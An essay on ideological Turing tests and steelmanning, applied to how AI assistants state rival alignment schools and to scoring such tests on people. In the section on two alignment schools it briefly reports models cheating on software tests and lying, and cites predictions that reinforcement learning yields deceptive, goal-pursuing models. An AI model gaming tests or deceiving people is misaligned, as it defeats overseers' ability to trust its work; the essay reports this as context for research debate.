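# Ideological Turing tests for language models and the fair statement of rival research schools

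## What an ideological Turing test is and what a research school is

An ideological Turing test checks whether someone can state a view they do not hold so well that people who hold it accept the statement, or cannot tell it from one of their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011 for disputes between political camps. The same test can be applied when a researcher asks an AI assistant to explain a rival school of thought, by checking whether the school's members would endorse the answer. The researcher can't settle this by reading the answer closely, because anyone who knew the school well enough to judge would hardly have needed to ask, so a member of the school has to check it.

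### Krugman's claim and Caplan's bet

In 2011 Sophie Roell, in *Books that Inspired a Liberal Economist*, asked the economist and columnist Paul Krugman whether liberals were so sure of being right that they paid little attention to conservative arguments. Krugman answered that liberals do listen and can therefore explain coherently what the other side thinks, but that in his experience conservatives cannot do the same. He said that a fierce opponent of Keynesian economics who is asked to explain a Keynesian argument does not even come close, and that a conservative who is asked what liberals want may say they want everybody on trains, because trains make people more open to collectivism.

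Caplan, a libertarian, replied on Econlib (2011) that Krugman was flattering himself but had stumbled on a good measure. He quoted John Stuart Mill's line that "He who knows only his own side of the case knows little of that", and said that being able to state opposing views as well as their proponents do is a real symptom of objectivity and wisdom. He also treated this ability as evidence about the views themselves. A position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be true if nearly everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing. He admitted that this works badly for highly idiosyncratic views, which may include those held by only a few dozen researchers.

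Caplan proposed joining a chat room with five liberal social scientists, all with doctorates and chosen at random. Liberal readers would question the six of them for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same with five libertarian social scientists, with libertarian readers questioning and voting. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, but he didn't set a passing score. Voters guessing at random would pick out the pretender one time in six, so about a sixth of them should pick out even a perfect imitator.

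Caplan borrowed the name from Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which an interrogator exchanges text with a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes that test as a measure of whether a system can stand in for a real person unnoticed. Caplan's test is about passing as someone who holds a particular view, so a model that passes Turing's test can still fail Caplan's by misstating a libertarian's argument.

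Caplan expected to win mainly because of what economists are taught, not because of open-mindedness. He wrote that nobody gets a doctorate in economics from Princeton without learning the standard arguments about market failure and Keynesian macroeconomics, but a student can easily finish without learning how libertarians differ from conservatives. The day before, David Henderson, another libertarian economist, had argued similarly on Econlib (2011) that people who have long been in the minority have had to learn the majority's arguments. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner compared this to Canadians knowing more about Americans than Americans know about them. If this is right, members of a small research school should describe the dominant school better than the dominant school's members describe the small one. But Krugman and Henderson were both reporting personal experience, and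 their experiences conflicted.

There was also disagreement about which groups the test should compare. *On all this Krugman Hubub* (2011), a blog post in Krugman's defence, pointed out that he had contrasted liberals with conservatives, and that libertarianism is a political position with no economic theory of its own. Caplan had in effect put forward libertarians instead of conservatives. He did see part of the difficulty. Following the economist Don Boudreaux, he wanted intellectuals compared with intellectuals and entertainers with entertainers, and he added that the people compared should be in the same field. Ayn Rand's failure to explain Keynes would show no more than Krugman's failure to explain the philosopher Robert Nozick. Whoever sets such a test has to decide which group's view contestants must explain before choosing the judges, and this can be the hardest part when the group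 is loosely defined.

The first attempts were much looser than the chat room. Within days Caplan was collecting them on Econlib (2011), where he linked to his own impersonation of a conservative and to a post in which the economist Brad DeLong, as Caplan described it, pretended to be a follower of Nozick. One reader objected that these were hardly Turing tests, since everybody knew who had written each piece and what they really believed. Ilya Somin, a libertarian who tried to write as a liberal, had the same problem. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) he reported that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded, partly, he thought, because they knew his politics and were on their guard. He may be right, but he was not an impartial judge of his own poor result, and without anonymous entries there is no way to check.

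In another Econlib post (2011), Caplan considered which questions would catch him out. He listed current events and personalities, which he didn't follow, and political moods he could barely imagine having. He also worried about current vocabulary, and thought he might pass more easily as a liberal of the 1930s. If asked for an argument, he expected to get carried away and argue at length for something that real liberals take for granted, which would mark him as an outsider even if a liberal could accept every step.

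A reader complained that the idea was drifting. The point had been to see whether people can articulate their opponents' beliefs, and faking their moods and interests was a different skill. This seems right, and the definition at the head of this section has two halves because of it. Adherents can accept a statement while knowing perfectly well that an outsider wrote it. Or they can fail to pick it out from among their own, which also demands the right accent. A researcher who wants a school explained needs the first and can do without most of the second. The accent can even mislead, since a pretender who has memorised a group's stock phrases may get past its members with little grasp of what the phrases mean. (The literature has a second name for the test, too: Pablo, in *Ideological Turing test*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces "political Turing test" to the philosopher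 Michael Hannon.)

### Faithful statements, steelmen and straw men

An adherent of a view is a person who holds it. A faithful statement of a view is one that its adherents recognise as what they believe and why they believe it. A steelman is the strongest version of a position that the speaker can build, whether or not its adherents argue that way. A straw man is a weakened or distorted version that is easier to refute than the original.

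The clause about reasons is easy to skip over, and DeLong's piece shows why it belongs there. He laid out Nozick's case as an argument in fourteen steps. A reader who knew Nozick's work replied that eight of the steps, and half of a ninth, were claims Nozick does not make. A statement can arrive at a conclusion its target would endorse and still be a straw man, if the route to it is somebody else's. (Another reader doubted that DeLong was pretending at all and took the post for mockery.)

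The best-known standard for stating a view fairly is older than Caplan's test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out four steps for criticising someone, drawing on rules that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport had formulated decades earlier. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reproduces the steps. The critic first restates the target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then lists points of agreement, especially the less obvious ones, and mentions anything learned from the target. Criticism is the fourth step. Dennett defended this procedure partly as a tactic, because opponents who have just heard a fair account of their view are readier to listen to objections.

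Dennett's rule, unlike Caplan's test, hides nobody's identity, and the judge is the person whose view is being restated. A reader of Caplan's blog mentioned a live version, the debates at the Long Now Foundation, in which each speaker had to restate the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction. Dennett's rule is also stricter than a requirement of accuracy. The person must find the restatement better put than their own version and still recognise the view as theirs, so the restatement can improve the wording and order but must not change the substance. A steelman may change the substance, and people disagree about whether that makes it more useful or less.

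Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observed that scientists and philosophers almost never follow the rule, and granted that it may often not be worth the trouble. He valued it most when he was reading to form a quick first impression of a debate. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a school they have never read is in roughly the same position.

### Two schools of AI alignment

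A research school is a group of researchers who share assumptions about which problems matter and which methods can solve them, though the methods need not be settled yet. Alex and Elizabeth, two researchers planning a study of how chaos theory took shape, consider defining a paradigm as a set of methods that people agree solve problems successfully. They note that people often call agent foundations "pre-paradigmatic". Researchers in agent foundations agree on the problem and on roughly what kind of answer they want, but they are still looking for methods.

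Agent foundations is a research school within AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its researchers want mathematical and philosophical theories of agency, decision and optimisation before they trust advanced systems. Researchers in empirical alignment, another school, run experiments on existing models.

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, gives an adherent's account of why the first school does so few experiments. He thinks an agent, roughly a thing that pursues goals, is the same kind of thing whatever it is made of, so researchers can study agents mathematically, as they can study computation without building a computer. The very powerful agents he worries about did not exist when he wrote. He thinks they would be fatally dangerous by default, so the risk of building one to study would outweigh what researchers could learn from it. Experiments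 on the models of the day would not help him either, because he thinks those models did not display the phenomenon he was trying to understand. In his view, researchers already have the information they need about agents but do not yet understand it. He compares this with Turing's work on his 1936 paper on computability, and doubts that Turing got unstuck by running experiments. The hope is to find the right concepts, prove theorems about them and use those theorems to build safe systems.

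The empirical school reasons from how existing models behave. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic wrote that it was most optimistic about a "multi-faceted, empirically-driven approach" to safety. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) is an example of this style of argument. It compares what happened with the prediction, made by some theories of how AI goes wrong, that heavy reinforcement learning (training by reward) would produce models that pursue their own goals and deceive people in the process. Early models of this kind did show worrying signs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Leike still concludes that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues similarly from trends. As models have become more capable, they have also scored better on several measures of alignment, including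 how well they follow their developers' written specifications, though the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

The two schools disagree mainly about whether existing models are examples of the thing that needs explaining. If they are, a theory of agency that doesn't apply to them has a serious problem. A critic argues this in a long reply to Altair's post. Humans and present-day models are both somewhat agentic and available for study, the critic writes, so why trust a theory about future systems that cannot be checked against either? The critic adds that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use, and that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. Another commenter answers that relativity, information theory and Turing machines owed a great deal to armchair thinking, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replies that such ideas became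 established when people tested them against observation and corrected them. Altair would presumably say that this works for physics because its objects can already be observed.

This dispute illustrates the terms above. "Agent foundations researchers think experiments on current models are worthless" is a straw man, because Altair says in a footnote that other parts of AI safety can usefully do such experiments, since their questions are different. "Empirical researchers think alignment is nearly solved" is another straw man. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a researcher at Anthropic judges most current models to be pretty well aligned but still considers the problem hard and unsolved. A steelman of agent foundations might say that its theorems will soon yield predictions to test on today's models. Many sceptics would find that version of the school more appealing, but Altair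 could not endorse it, since he writes that he has never once felt the need to run an experiment.

He might not speak for everyone, and he writes "I" on purpose to avoid attributing his views to other researchers, though he suspects that most of them agree. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a discussion among people in the field, uses "agent foundations" for something broader than the older work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drew on decision theory and logic. A statement that satisfies someone who follows the older work could seem too narrow to a participant in that discussion.

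### How a language model comes by its picture of a school

A language model first learns by predicting text from a very large collection, so what it can later produce about agent foundations starts from what people have written about the field. That includes members' posts and papers, critics' replies, and summaries by people who read neither carefully. Adherents may not have written most of it. For example, the critic's comment beneath Altair's post opens with a warning that it is significantly longer than the post, so a model trained on that page sees more words from someone who thinks the field makes no sense than from the person explaining it.

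Developers then train the model further, rewarding the kinds of answer they or their raters prefer. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) points out that the many human design choices in building a model can engrain particular views, whether or not anyone intends it. According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), the same learned parameters and alignment procedures that produce a model's political leanings also shape its answer when a user only asks for information about a policy. Both works are about politics, so applying them to research schools is an extrapolation, but the mechanism doesn't look specific to politics. For example, a preference for measured, balanced answers could lead a model to change Altair's "fatally dangerous by default" into a remark about potential risks, a difference his colleagues would notice.

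The last factor is the prompt, which is all the text the model has when it answers. A user can paste in a school's own papers, or the assistant can fetch them with a search tool, so that the model can work from those texts instead of what it retained from training. The prompt can also assign a role. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* measures models while they answer as a voter, a legislator or a judge. It treats the results as positions tied to that role and makes no claim about inner beliefs. Similarly, a model's "picture" of a school is shorthand for what it tends to write when asked in a certain way. A user who gets a poor answer usually can't change the training, but can change the question and supply better texts.

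## Whether to ask for the accurate statement or the strongest one

Before questioning a model, a user has to decide whether to ask what a school believes or what the best case for its conclusions would be. These requests can have different right answers, though many people treat them as the same. Adherents do not always hold a view for the best available reason, and they might disown the reason an outsider finds best. A test that asks for one and is scored on the other will therefore mark good answers wrong.

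### One claim in three versions

A claim common in agent foundations is that experiments on present models will not carry over to far more capable ones without a theory of agency. As a straw man it might read:

> Agent foundations researchers believe that nothing true of a current model could ever be true of a more powerful one, so they refuse to look at any data until the mathematics is finished.

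An attempt at a faithful statement, using what Altair and others in the school have written, comes out longer:

> We worry about very powerful agents, but none exist yet, and building one to study would be far too dangerous. Current models do not display what we are trying to understand, so we cannot tell from a result about them whether it would hold for a powerful agent. To judge that, we would need to know what an agent is and which of its properties stay the same as it becomes more capable, and we are confused about both. We therefore have to work out these concepts first, and we expect to do so mainly by thinking and proving theorems.

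If someone asked a researcher in empirical alignment for the strongest version, the answer might be this:

> We learn more from experiments on present models when we have a good theory of what to look for. Work on agency can supply hypotheses for experimenters to test, for example about how a model comes to pursue goals. A result that fits a successful theory is more likely to hold for the next generation of models.

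The straw man is easy to spot, mostly because the words "ever" and "any" overstate the claim. The outsider's steelman is harder to catch because every sentence in it is reasonable. Its flaw is that an empirical researcher could have agreed with all of it before hearing of agent foundations. The outsider started with a claim that, if true, would make much of the evidence from present models irrelevant, and ended with one that commits people to reading some theory at most.

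Altair would have two reasons to reject it. It leaves out the premise that present models do not display the phenomenon, and much of his case depends on that premise. It also presents theory as valuable because of the experiments that come out of it, whereas he writes in *Agent foundations* that he finds it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his work. According to the same post, the closest he comes to running one is searching for papers on the ideas he is developing or checking his thinking with other researchers.

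Some of his colleagues might be more receptive. One person defending the field against a critic wrote of trying to develop a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. But even that is quite different from the steelman, because the predictions would serve to test the theory, which would still be the goal.

The faithful statement is only a candidate until adherents have read and accepted it. The school has more than one argument for the claim. A sympathetic commenter once compared agent foundations to quantum mechanics, arguing that as learning machines grow, researchers will enter a regime where their present intuitions fail and theories of ideal agents may be among the few guides left. This is a decent argument, and it doesn't weaken the original claim. A defender of the field called it an interesting framing but replied that their own motivation came mostly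 from elsewhere. They wrote that the field can also be seen as an attempt to become less confused about the key concepts.

Outsiders can also describe a school as more ambitious than it is. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, a researcher says they are not aiming for provably safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) and describes proofs as a method for understanding how systems behave. An account that made guaranteed safety the goal would sound grander but would misrepresent this researcher.

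So fidelity and strength should be judged separately. Adherents of a school can settle whether a statement of its view is faithful, but they have no special authority on how well an argument supports its conclusion.

### The case against steelmanning

Rob Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, collected several years of complaints about steelmanning, his own and other people's. He grants that steelmanning is a useful niche skill, but he would rather people organised their arguments around learning about the subject, passing each other's ideological Turing tests (ITTs), and finding cruxes, the points that would change somebody's mind. He wants people to describe an opponent's beliefs and reasoning correctly, and does not care whether they can imitate the jargon.

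Bensinger's main argument is that what a person believes is a question of fact. Anyone who answers it with the most creditable thing the person could have meant is selecting for something other than truth. This also protects mistakes, because nobody corrects a wrong belief once a charitable listener has replaced it with a better one. Passing an ideological Turing test can therefore mean focusing on the less plausible things that people think. Bensinger also suggests practising keeping the accurate statement and the strongest one apart by writing steelmen that openly say the original claim is false.

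Two of the people he quotes have had their own arguments steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resembled his actual views. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the institute behind the older work in agent foundations. He thinks steelmanning is for someone who has met only a bad popular version of an idea, such as Deepak Chopra's quantum mechanics, and wonders what a smart person might think. When dealing with people they respect, he thinks, people should try to pass their ideological Turing test. He accepts a steelman if the speaker openly presents it as a report of their own assumptions. He also accepts it when a listener rejects the argument for a conclusion, grants the conclusion for some other reason, and asks whether that is enough to continue the discussion. The other person may answer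 that it isn't, because the exact argument matters later.

In the agent-foundations case, the reason for accepting more theory clearly matters later. An adherent goes on to doubt reassuring experiments, but someone who accepted more theory because it improves experiments has no new reason to doubt them.

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Against steelmanning* that even an honest critic is an unreliable guide to the best version of an idea. He describes turning down a Washington Post editor who wanted him to make the strongest possible case for Donald Trump's economic proposals. If he honestly tried to defend mass deportation, he might argue that it would make room for a lot more legal immigration, which its supporters probably don't want. The empirical researcher's steelman fails in the same way, because it appeals to its writer but to hardly anyone whose view it is supposed to defend.

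An improved argument can also be unfair to third parties. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call an improper improvement an "iron man". *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) describes the case of the Republican congressman Eric Cantor, who denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, was right that Reagan had. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing for a much more defensible claim, that taxes fell overall under Reagan, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. By replacing Cantor's claim, the blogger made Stahl's accurate criticism look like an attack on a straw man.

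The same could happen to the critic who complained under Altair's post that nobody can check his theories against humans or current models. If the school claimed only that theory suggests useful experiments, that critic would seem not to have read the post.

In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, Aikin and Casey (2016) accept some improvements to an opponent's argument. They think that arguing against the ablest opponent is more likely to reveal the truth, and that a critic who cannot find such an opponent may have to construct one. A teacher who restates a student's half-formed worry about the philosopher John Rawls as a serious objection may be showing the student how to do better. Aikin and Casey use the difference between proper and improper improvements to mark the limits of open-mindedness.

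### The case for steelmanning

In January 2024 Zack M. Davis replied that Bensinger had it backwards. To pass an ideological Turing test, a person must model somebody else's model of the world, and Davis is usually more interested in the world itself. He says he could not pass as a believer in Islam or in extrasensory perception. He considers this a gap in his understanding but accepts it, because he has strong reasons to think those beliefs are false and no time to find out why others hold them. He also doesn't want people to have to pass a test on his own views before they criticise him, because that would make it harder to tell him about his mistakes.

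But he expects anyone who wants the truth to repair arguments as a matter of course. If fixing a flawed criticism exposes a real weakness in his ideas, he has learned something he would have missed by rebutting the original. He compares this with programming, where people routinely accept a suggestion from a colleague or an AI assistant with changes of their own, and have no special name for doing so. He would save the ideological Turing test for conversations in trouble, such as when someone keeps misstating the other side, or makes arguments worse while believing they are improving them.

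A commenter asked how anyone can steelman an idea without understanding it first. Davis agreed that people who would do very badly on the test should say "I don't get it" instead of attempting a steelman. But he thinks understanding comes in degrees, and that readers can often follow an argument well enough to improve it even if they couldn't have written it.

Another commenter had a better objection. Suppose a position rests on five arguments. Its holder leaves out one that seems too obvious to mention and two that are too subtle for an already long post. The reader then slightly misunderstands the other two. However skilfully the reader improves those two, the result may be weaker than the case the holder had in mind, and a reader who never tries to pass the test won't find out. A steelman of agent foundations could easily go wrong in this way. Researchers in the field may not bother to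 tell each other that present models lack the thing they study, so an outsider who reads one of their exchanges about theory and experiment could improve the rest of the argument but miss this crucial premise.

Davis's comparison with programming also depends on checks that a newcomer to a school doesn't have. A colleague can object to the changed code, and both programmers can run it. When a model rewrites Altair's argument for a newcomer, no adherent is in the conversation to object, and the newcomer can't test the new version by running it.

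When the other person is present, offering a better version of their argument can save a lot of time. One defender of steelmanning described arguing about free will for more than an hour with a religious person who turned out to accept the main point and object mostly to how the defender put it. The defender thought they would have had common ground to work from if the religious person had steelmanned the defender's argument early on.

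JP Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more modest case. He writes that a steelman should be the strongest version of a view as judged by the person doing the steelmanning, who is trying to improve their own picture of the world. He imagines not liking dogs much and having a friend who tells him to get one, mainly because dogs are so joyful. That doesn't convince him, but the friend also mentions that a dog makes the house feel less empty, which gives him the idea of getting a cat. He has learned something from the friend, even though the friend didn't recommend a cat.

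Addison tells people to think of a steelman as fanfiction of their idea, and asks anyone who offers one to make clear that it is their own version. He recommends trying to understand the other person during the conversation and steelmanning afterwards, and he thinks understanding them first makes the steelman better. He admits that he often stops at the steelman because passing the ideological Turing test is harder, and that he might learn more if he didn't.

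On these terms, the empirical researcher may offer their version of the agent-foundations claim as their own idea, but attributing it to the agent-foundations school would misreport the school's view.

Bensinger and Davis disagree about how often people need each skill, and neither offers much evidence beyond examples and experience. A user who wants a rival school explained doesn't need that disagreement settled, because the user is asking what certain researchers believe. Davis's preference for studying the world directly doesn't help answer that question, since those beliefs are the part of the world being studied.

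### What understanding an opponent is worth

Hannon (2020), in *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*, argues that political discussion can help people understand views they go on rejecting, even when it leaves their beliefs about policy no more accurate. They may come to see why a course of action seems the most sensible one to someone else, even if it isn't. To understand someone in this sense is not only to feel for them but to imagine having their beliefs and aims, while setting aside one's own, until their actions make sense.

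Hannon then asks how anyone could tell that they had succeeded, and he introduces Caplan's test as a useful heuristic but not a perfect criterion. He says it keeps people from idly speculating about whether partisans understand each other and provides a way to test people who boast of understanding the other side. A Democrat who said that people voted for Trump because they are stupid would obviously fail.

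He reports no results from such a test. Drawing on work by the political scientist Diana Mutz, he makes the plausible prediction that the most politically active citizens are the least likely to pass, since they rarely talk to people who disagree with them and tend to be worse at explaining the other side's reasons. His evidence that discussion can help includes an experiment by Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues, in which empathy towards an outgroup rose when people discussed immigration for four hours with trained moderators. However, people can feel more empathy for a group without being able to state its case.

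Hannon also accepts the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's point that people may not know why they hold their views, and may offer rationalisations. If so, adherents who accept a statement of their view are endorsing the reasons they give, which might not be the reasons they hold it. This matters less for a research school than in politics, because an outsider mostly needs the reasons that members give in public. Their papers build on those reasons, and a critic has to answer them.

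### Which one to ask for

Someone who wants to learn what a school thinks should ask for the accurate statement. This matters for a newcomer, and even more for a critic about to publish. The answer may be unimpressive, but that doesn't mean it is unfair. In *The Straw Man Straw Man*, Caplan points out that attacking a foolish position is not straw-manning if the person really holds it.

Someone who wants to know whether a conclusion is true should ask for the strongest argument for it, whoever thought of it. The argument can change, but the conclusion must stay the same. In the worked example, the conclusion is that results from experiments on present models will not carry over to far more capable systems without a theory of agency. The comparison with quantum mechanics supports this conclusion. The empirical researcher's version says that theory suggests useful experiments, which supports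 a different conclusion, so it fails both as a steelman and as an accurate report.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *In favor of steelmanning* describes a harsher way to test a conclusion, and admits that it is not very nice. The critic finds a false assumption, shows how to do without it, shows that the argument still fails, and then does the same with the next fault. The critic learns more this way than by refuting the faithful statement, which shows only that the adherents' own reasons are bad. If one of the repairs works, the school may be right for a reason it never gave.

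It is often best to ask for both the accurate statement and the strongest one. In a textbook, the philosopher Michael Huemer advises readers to answer the strongest arguments for opposing views and to state those views as their holders would. Caplan objected on Econlib in 2021 that nobody can do both at once if nearly all the holders rely on weak arguments. His own approach is to criticise the popular arguments first and the steelman second.

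A user can ask a model to follow the same order, with the faithful statement first, under the school's name, and then the steelman, labelled separately as the model's own. The steelman should come with a list of every premise it adds, drops or replaces, and a note of whether any adherent has argued for the new ones. For the empirical researcher's version, the list would show that the steelman drops the premise that present models do not display the phenomenon, and replaces "the concepts have to come first" with "experiments go better with theory". Even a reader who had never heard of Altair could see from those two entries that the subject had changed. If the answers are going to judges, adherents should score the faithful statement for whether they recognise it. The steelman's judges need to be able to assess the argument, but they do not have to belong to the school.

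## Formats and pass marks in tests on people

Anyone who runs an ideological Turing test has to decide what the contestants will write, what to ask the judges and which result counts as a pass. Researchers who have run the test on people made these decisions differently, which partly explains why they reached different conclusions about how well people understand their opponents.

### Asking adherents whether they agree

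Robyn Dawes and two colleagues ran an early version of the test in 1972, almost forty years before Caplan named it. EconLog (2013) quotes the psychologist Clark McCauley's description of it. Students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War wrote statements they thought the typical hawk on campus would endorse, and others for the typical dove. Other hawks then agreed or disagreed with the hawk statements, and other doves with the dove statements. The hawks rejected 16 of the 40 statements by doves as too extreme, but also rejected 11 of the 40 by fellow hawks. The doves rejected 9 of the 40 by hawks and 8 of the 40 by fellow doves.

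The insider baseline is how adherents rate statements by fellow adherents. Without this comparison, doves would seem to have misjudged hawks two times in five. Their excess over the baseline is five statements in forty, and the hawks' excess is one. McCauley concluded that doves significantly exaggerated how extreme the typical hawk was, while hawks showed only a weak tendency to exaggerate how extreme doves were.

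Dawes and his colleagues thought people might exaggerate because they find signs of moderation harder to take in, or because an extreme opponent's arguments are less persuasive. A reader of the EconLog post suggested that the doves could have been accurately describing a different group, since the people who call themselves hawks may be a broader set than the people doves think of as hawks. The reader gave the example of an outsider trying to write as a libertarian. The outsider might write as the sort of person who agrees with Caplan's blog, and the economist Greg Mankiw, who has also called himself a libertarian, would find the result too extreme. The narrower and broader senses of "agent foundations" could cause the same problem.

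In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) ran a much larger test of this kind in the UK. They recruited 600 writers online, 100 from each side of three disputes: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each writer gave three reasons for their own position and three for the opposite one. For the opposite position, they were asked to imagine chatting with someone who held it and to write down what that person might say. Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side, then each rated 60 reasons on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

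The researchers deliberately asked about agreement with a reason, not whether it was good or valid. They assume that people who hold a view have many reasons for it, of varying quality, and they wanted to know whether outsiders are familiar with the common ones. They were therefore asking for an accurate statement rather than a steelman.

Someone testing accounts of a research school would do better to ask adherents whether a statement represents their school faithfully than whether they agree with it. Most agent-foundations researchers would agree that advanced AI could be dangerous, but so would many empirical alignment researchers. A contestant could get high agreement ratings by writing only statements like that, without mentioning what sets the school apart. The judges also need to see a whole argument, because a list of separate reasons doesn't show whether the writer knows how they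 fit together.

Brand and colleagues also edited the reasons before anyone rated them. They removed sarcasm and insults and put everything into the first person, so that a remark that "they" might be scared of needles became "I am scared of needles". One writer had described opponents of the vaccines as idiots who think they will become magnetic or have trackers in them, and the raters saw only a first-person statement of that belief. The editing kept raters from recognising outsiders by their grammar or scorn, so they had to judge the content. But it also means that the results describe edited versions of what people wrote. A writer who could describe opponents only with contempt might have passed because the researchers had removed it. If the judges had been asked whether the writer really held the view, the same editing would have destroyed some of the best evidence.

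### Fixed and relative pass marks

Brand and colleagues fixed two pass marks before collecting their data. Under the absolute criterion, a reason passes if an adherent of the imitated view rates it 6 or 7 on the scale ("agree" or "strongly agree"). Under the relative criterion, it passes if the rating is at or above the insider baseline (the average rating that adherents gave to reasons by fellow adherents), rounded to the nearest whole point. Each rating was scored separately, so a pass rate of 71% means that 71% of ratings reached the mark, not that 71% of writers passed.

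The table sets each group's imitations beside the genuine reasons they have to match. The relative marks follow from the rounding rule.

| Writers | Side they imitated | Average rating of genuine reasons | Average rating of imitations | Relative mark | Absolute pass rate | Relative pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 6 | 71% | 71% |
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4 | 32% | 71% |
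| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 6 | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 6 | 49% | 54% |
| Leavers | Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 5 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers | Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 5 | 44% | 66% |

(One row doesn't fit the rule. An average of 5.57 rounds to 6, which is also the absolute mark, so the two pass rates for vaccine supporters should be the same. The published figures are 49% and 54%.)

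Vegans and non-vegans faced very different judges when imitating each other, which makes their results on the absolute mark hard to compare. By that mark, non-vegans seem more than twice as good at imitating vegans as vegans are at imitating non-vegans. Vegan judges gave their own side's reasons an average of 6.00. Non-vegan judges gave theirs only 4.49, barely above "neither agree nor disagree", and rated the reasons for veganism slightly higher, at 4.55. Most people who eat meat probably have no developed case for it. The vegans' imitations scored 4.46, almost the same as real non-vegans' reasons, but failed the absolute mark because the non-vegan judges rarely agreed strongly with anything.

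The relative mark removes this unfairness, but it makes the test very easy to pass. Real non-vegans rated their own side 4.49 on average, which rounds to 4, so a rating of "neither agree nor disagree" counts as a pass. Under this mark 71% of ratings passed, but only 32% of all ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Another 39% were "somewhat agree" or "neither agree nor disagree". If the non-vegans' average had been two hundredths of a point higher, it would have rounded to 5 and every neutral answer would have failed. For this group, a pass by the relative mark doesn't even show that a statement is on the right side, because the average reason for veganism scored 4.55 and would have passed as a reason against it.

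Rounding also makes it hard to compare the topics. Brand and colleagues report relative pass rates of about 54% for vaccines, 64% for Brexit and 71% for veganism, which suggests that people had most trouble with vaccines. However, to pass on the relative mark, imitations had to reach 6 on vaccines but only 5 on Brexit. On the absolute mark, which is the same for every topic, the vaccine imitations did slightly better than the Brexit ones. A simpler comparison, which does not depend on rounding, is the gap in average rating between genuine reasons and imitations. It is about a quarter of a point for both sides on Brexit and more than half a point for both sides on vaccines, which supports the original ordering.

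A pass rate also needs its own insider baseline, which is how often genuine statements reach the same mark. Some genuine reasons fall below the mark, so an imitator who did as well as a real adherent would not pass every time. If 60% of the genuine pro-vaccine ratings reached 6, a pass rate of 54% for imitations would be very good, but if 90% did, it would be poor. Brand and colleagues leave open whether their figures are a surprising success or a surprising failure, and a tester can settle this by reporting the baseline.

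The choice of mark also affected their finding that, as they had predicted, people who pass think better of their opponents. On veganism, 44% of participants who failed the absolute mark rejected the idea that their opponents are immoral, compared with 70% of those who passed. With the relative mark, the figures were 56% and 58%. The larger difference probably has little to do with understanding. Non-vegans passed the absolute mark far more often than vegans did, and vegans have more reason to consider the other side immoral, so the difference between those who passed and those who failed was partly a difference between non-vegans and vegans.

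People who said they often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass, and on veganism they were less likely to pass by the absolute mark. The researchers also did not find that members of a minority did better, though this would be expected if minorities have to learn the majority's case, as David Henderson argued. This is evidence against Henderson, but it comes from national controversies in which almost everyone had heard both sides, whereas people outside a small research school have usually heard very little from it.

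### Asking judges whether the writer is real

In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History, Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols asked judges to spot writers who were pretending to belong to the other party. In 2019 they recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans through an online marketplace for small tasks and had each write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half of the writers had to pretend. Writers earned a bonus if they convinced most of their readers. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements, labelled each one real or fake, and earned more for correct answers.

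Researchers often score guesses like these with d-prime, a measure of how well judges tell real statements from imitations. Let H be the share of real statements that a judge calls real, and let F be the share of fake statements that the same judge calls real. Then

d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. A judge who calls 70% of the real statements and 30% of the fakes real has a d-prime of about 1.05. A judge who calls 80% of the real statements real may seem perceptive, but if the same judge also calls 80% of the fakes real, d-prime is zero, which is chance. The comparison with genuine statements is built into the formula, so judges who believe everyone, or nobody, do not distort the result.

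If a judge calls every real statement real, z(H) is infinite, which can easily happen when each judge sees only a few statements. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) describe methods that avoid this problem by fitting one statistical model to all the individual decisions. Researchers also report a second number, c, for the judges' general leaning towards one answer, but the sign convention varies. A positive c means that judges lean towards "pretender" in Arsal and colleagues' paper and towards "real" in Mastroianni and colleagues'.

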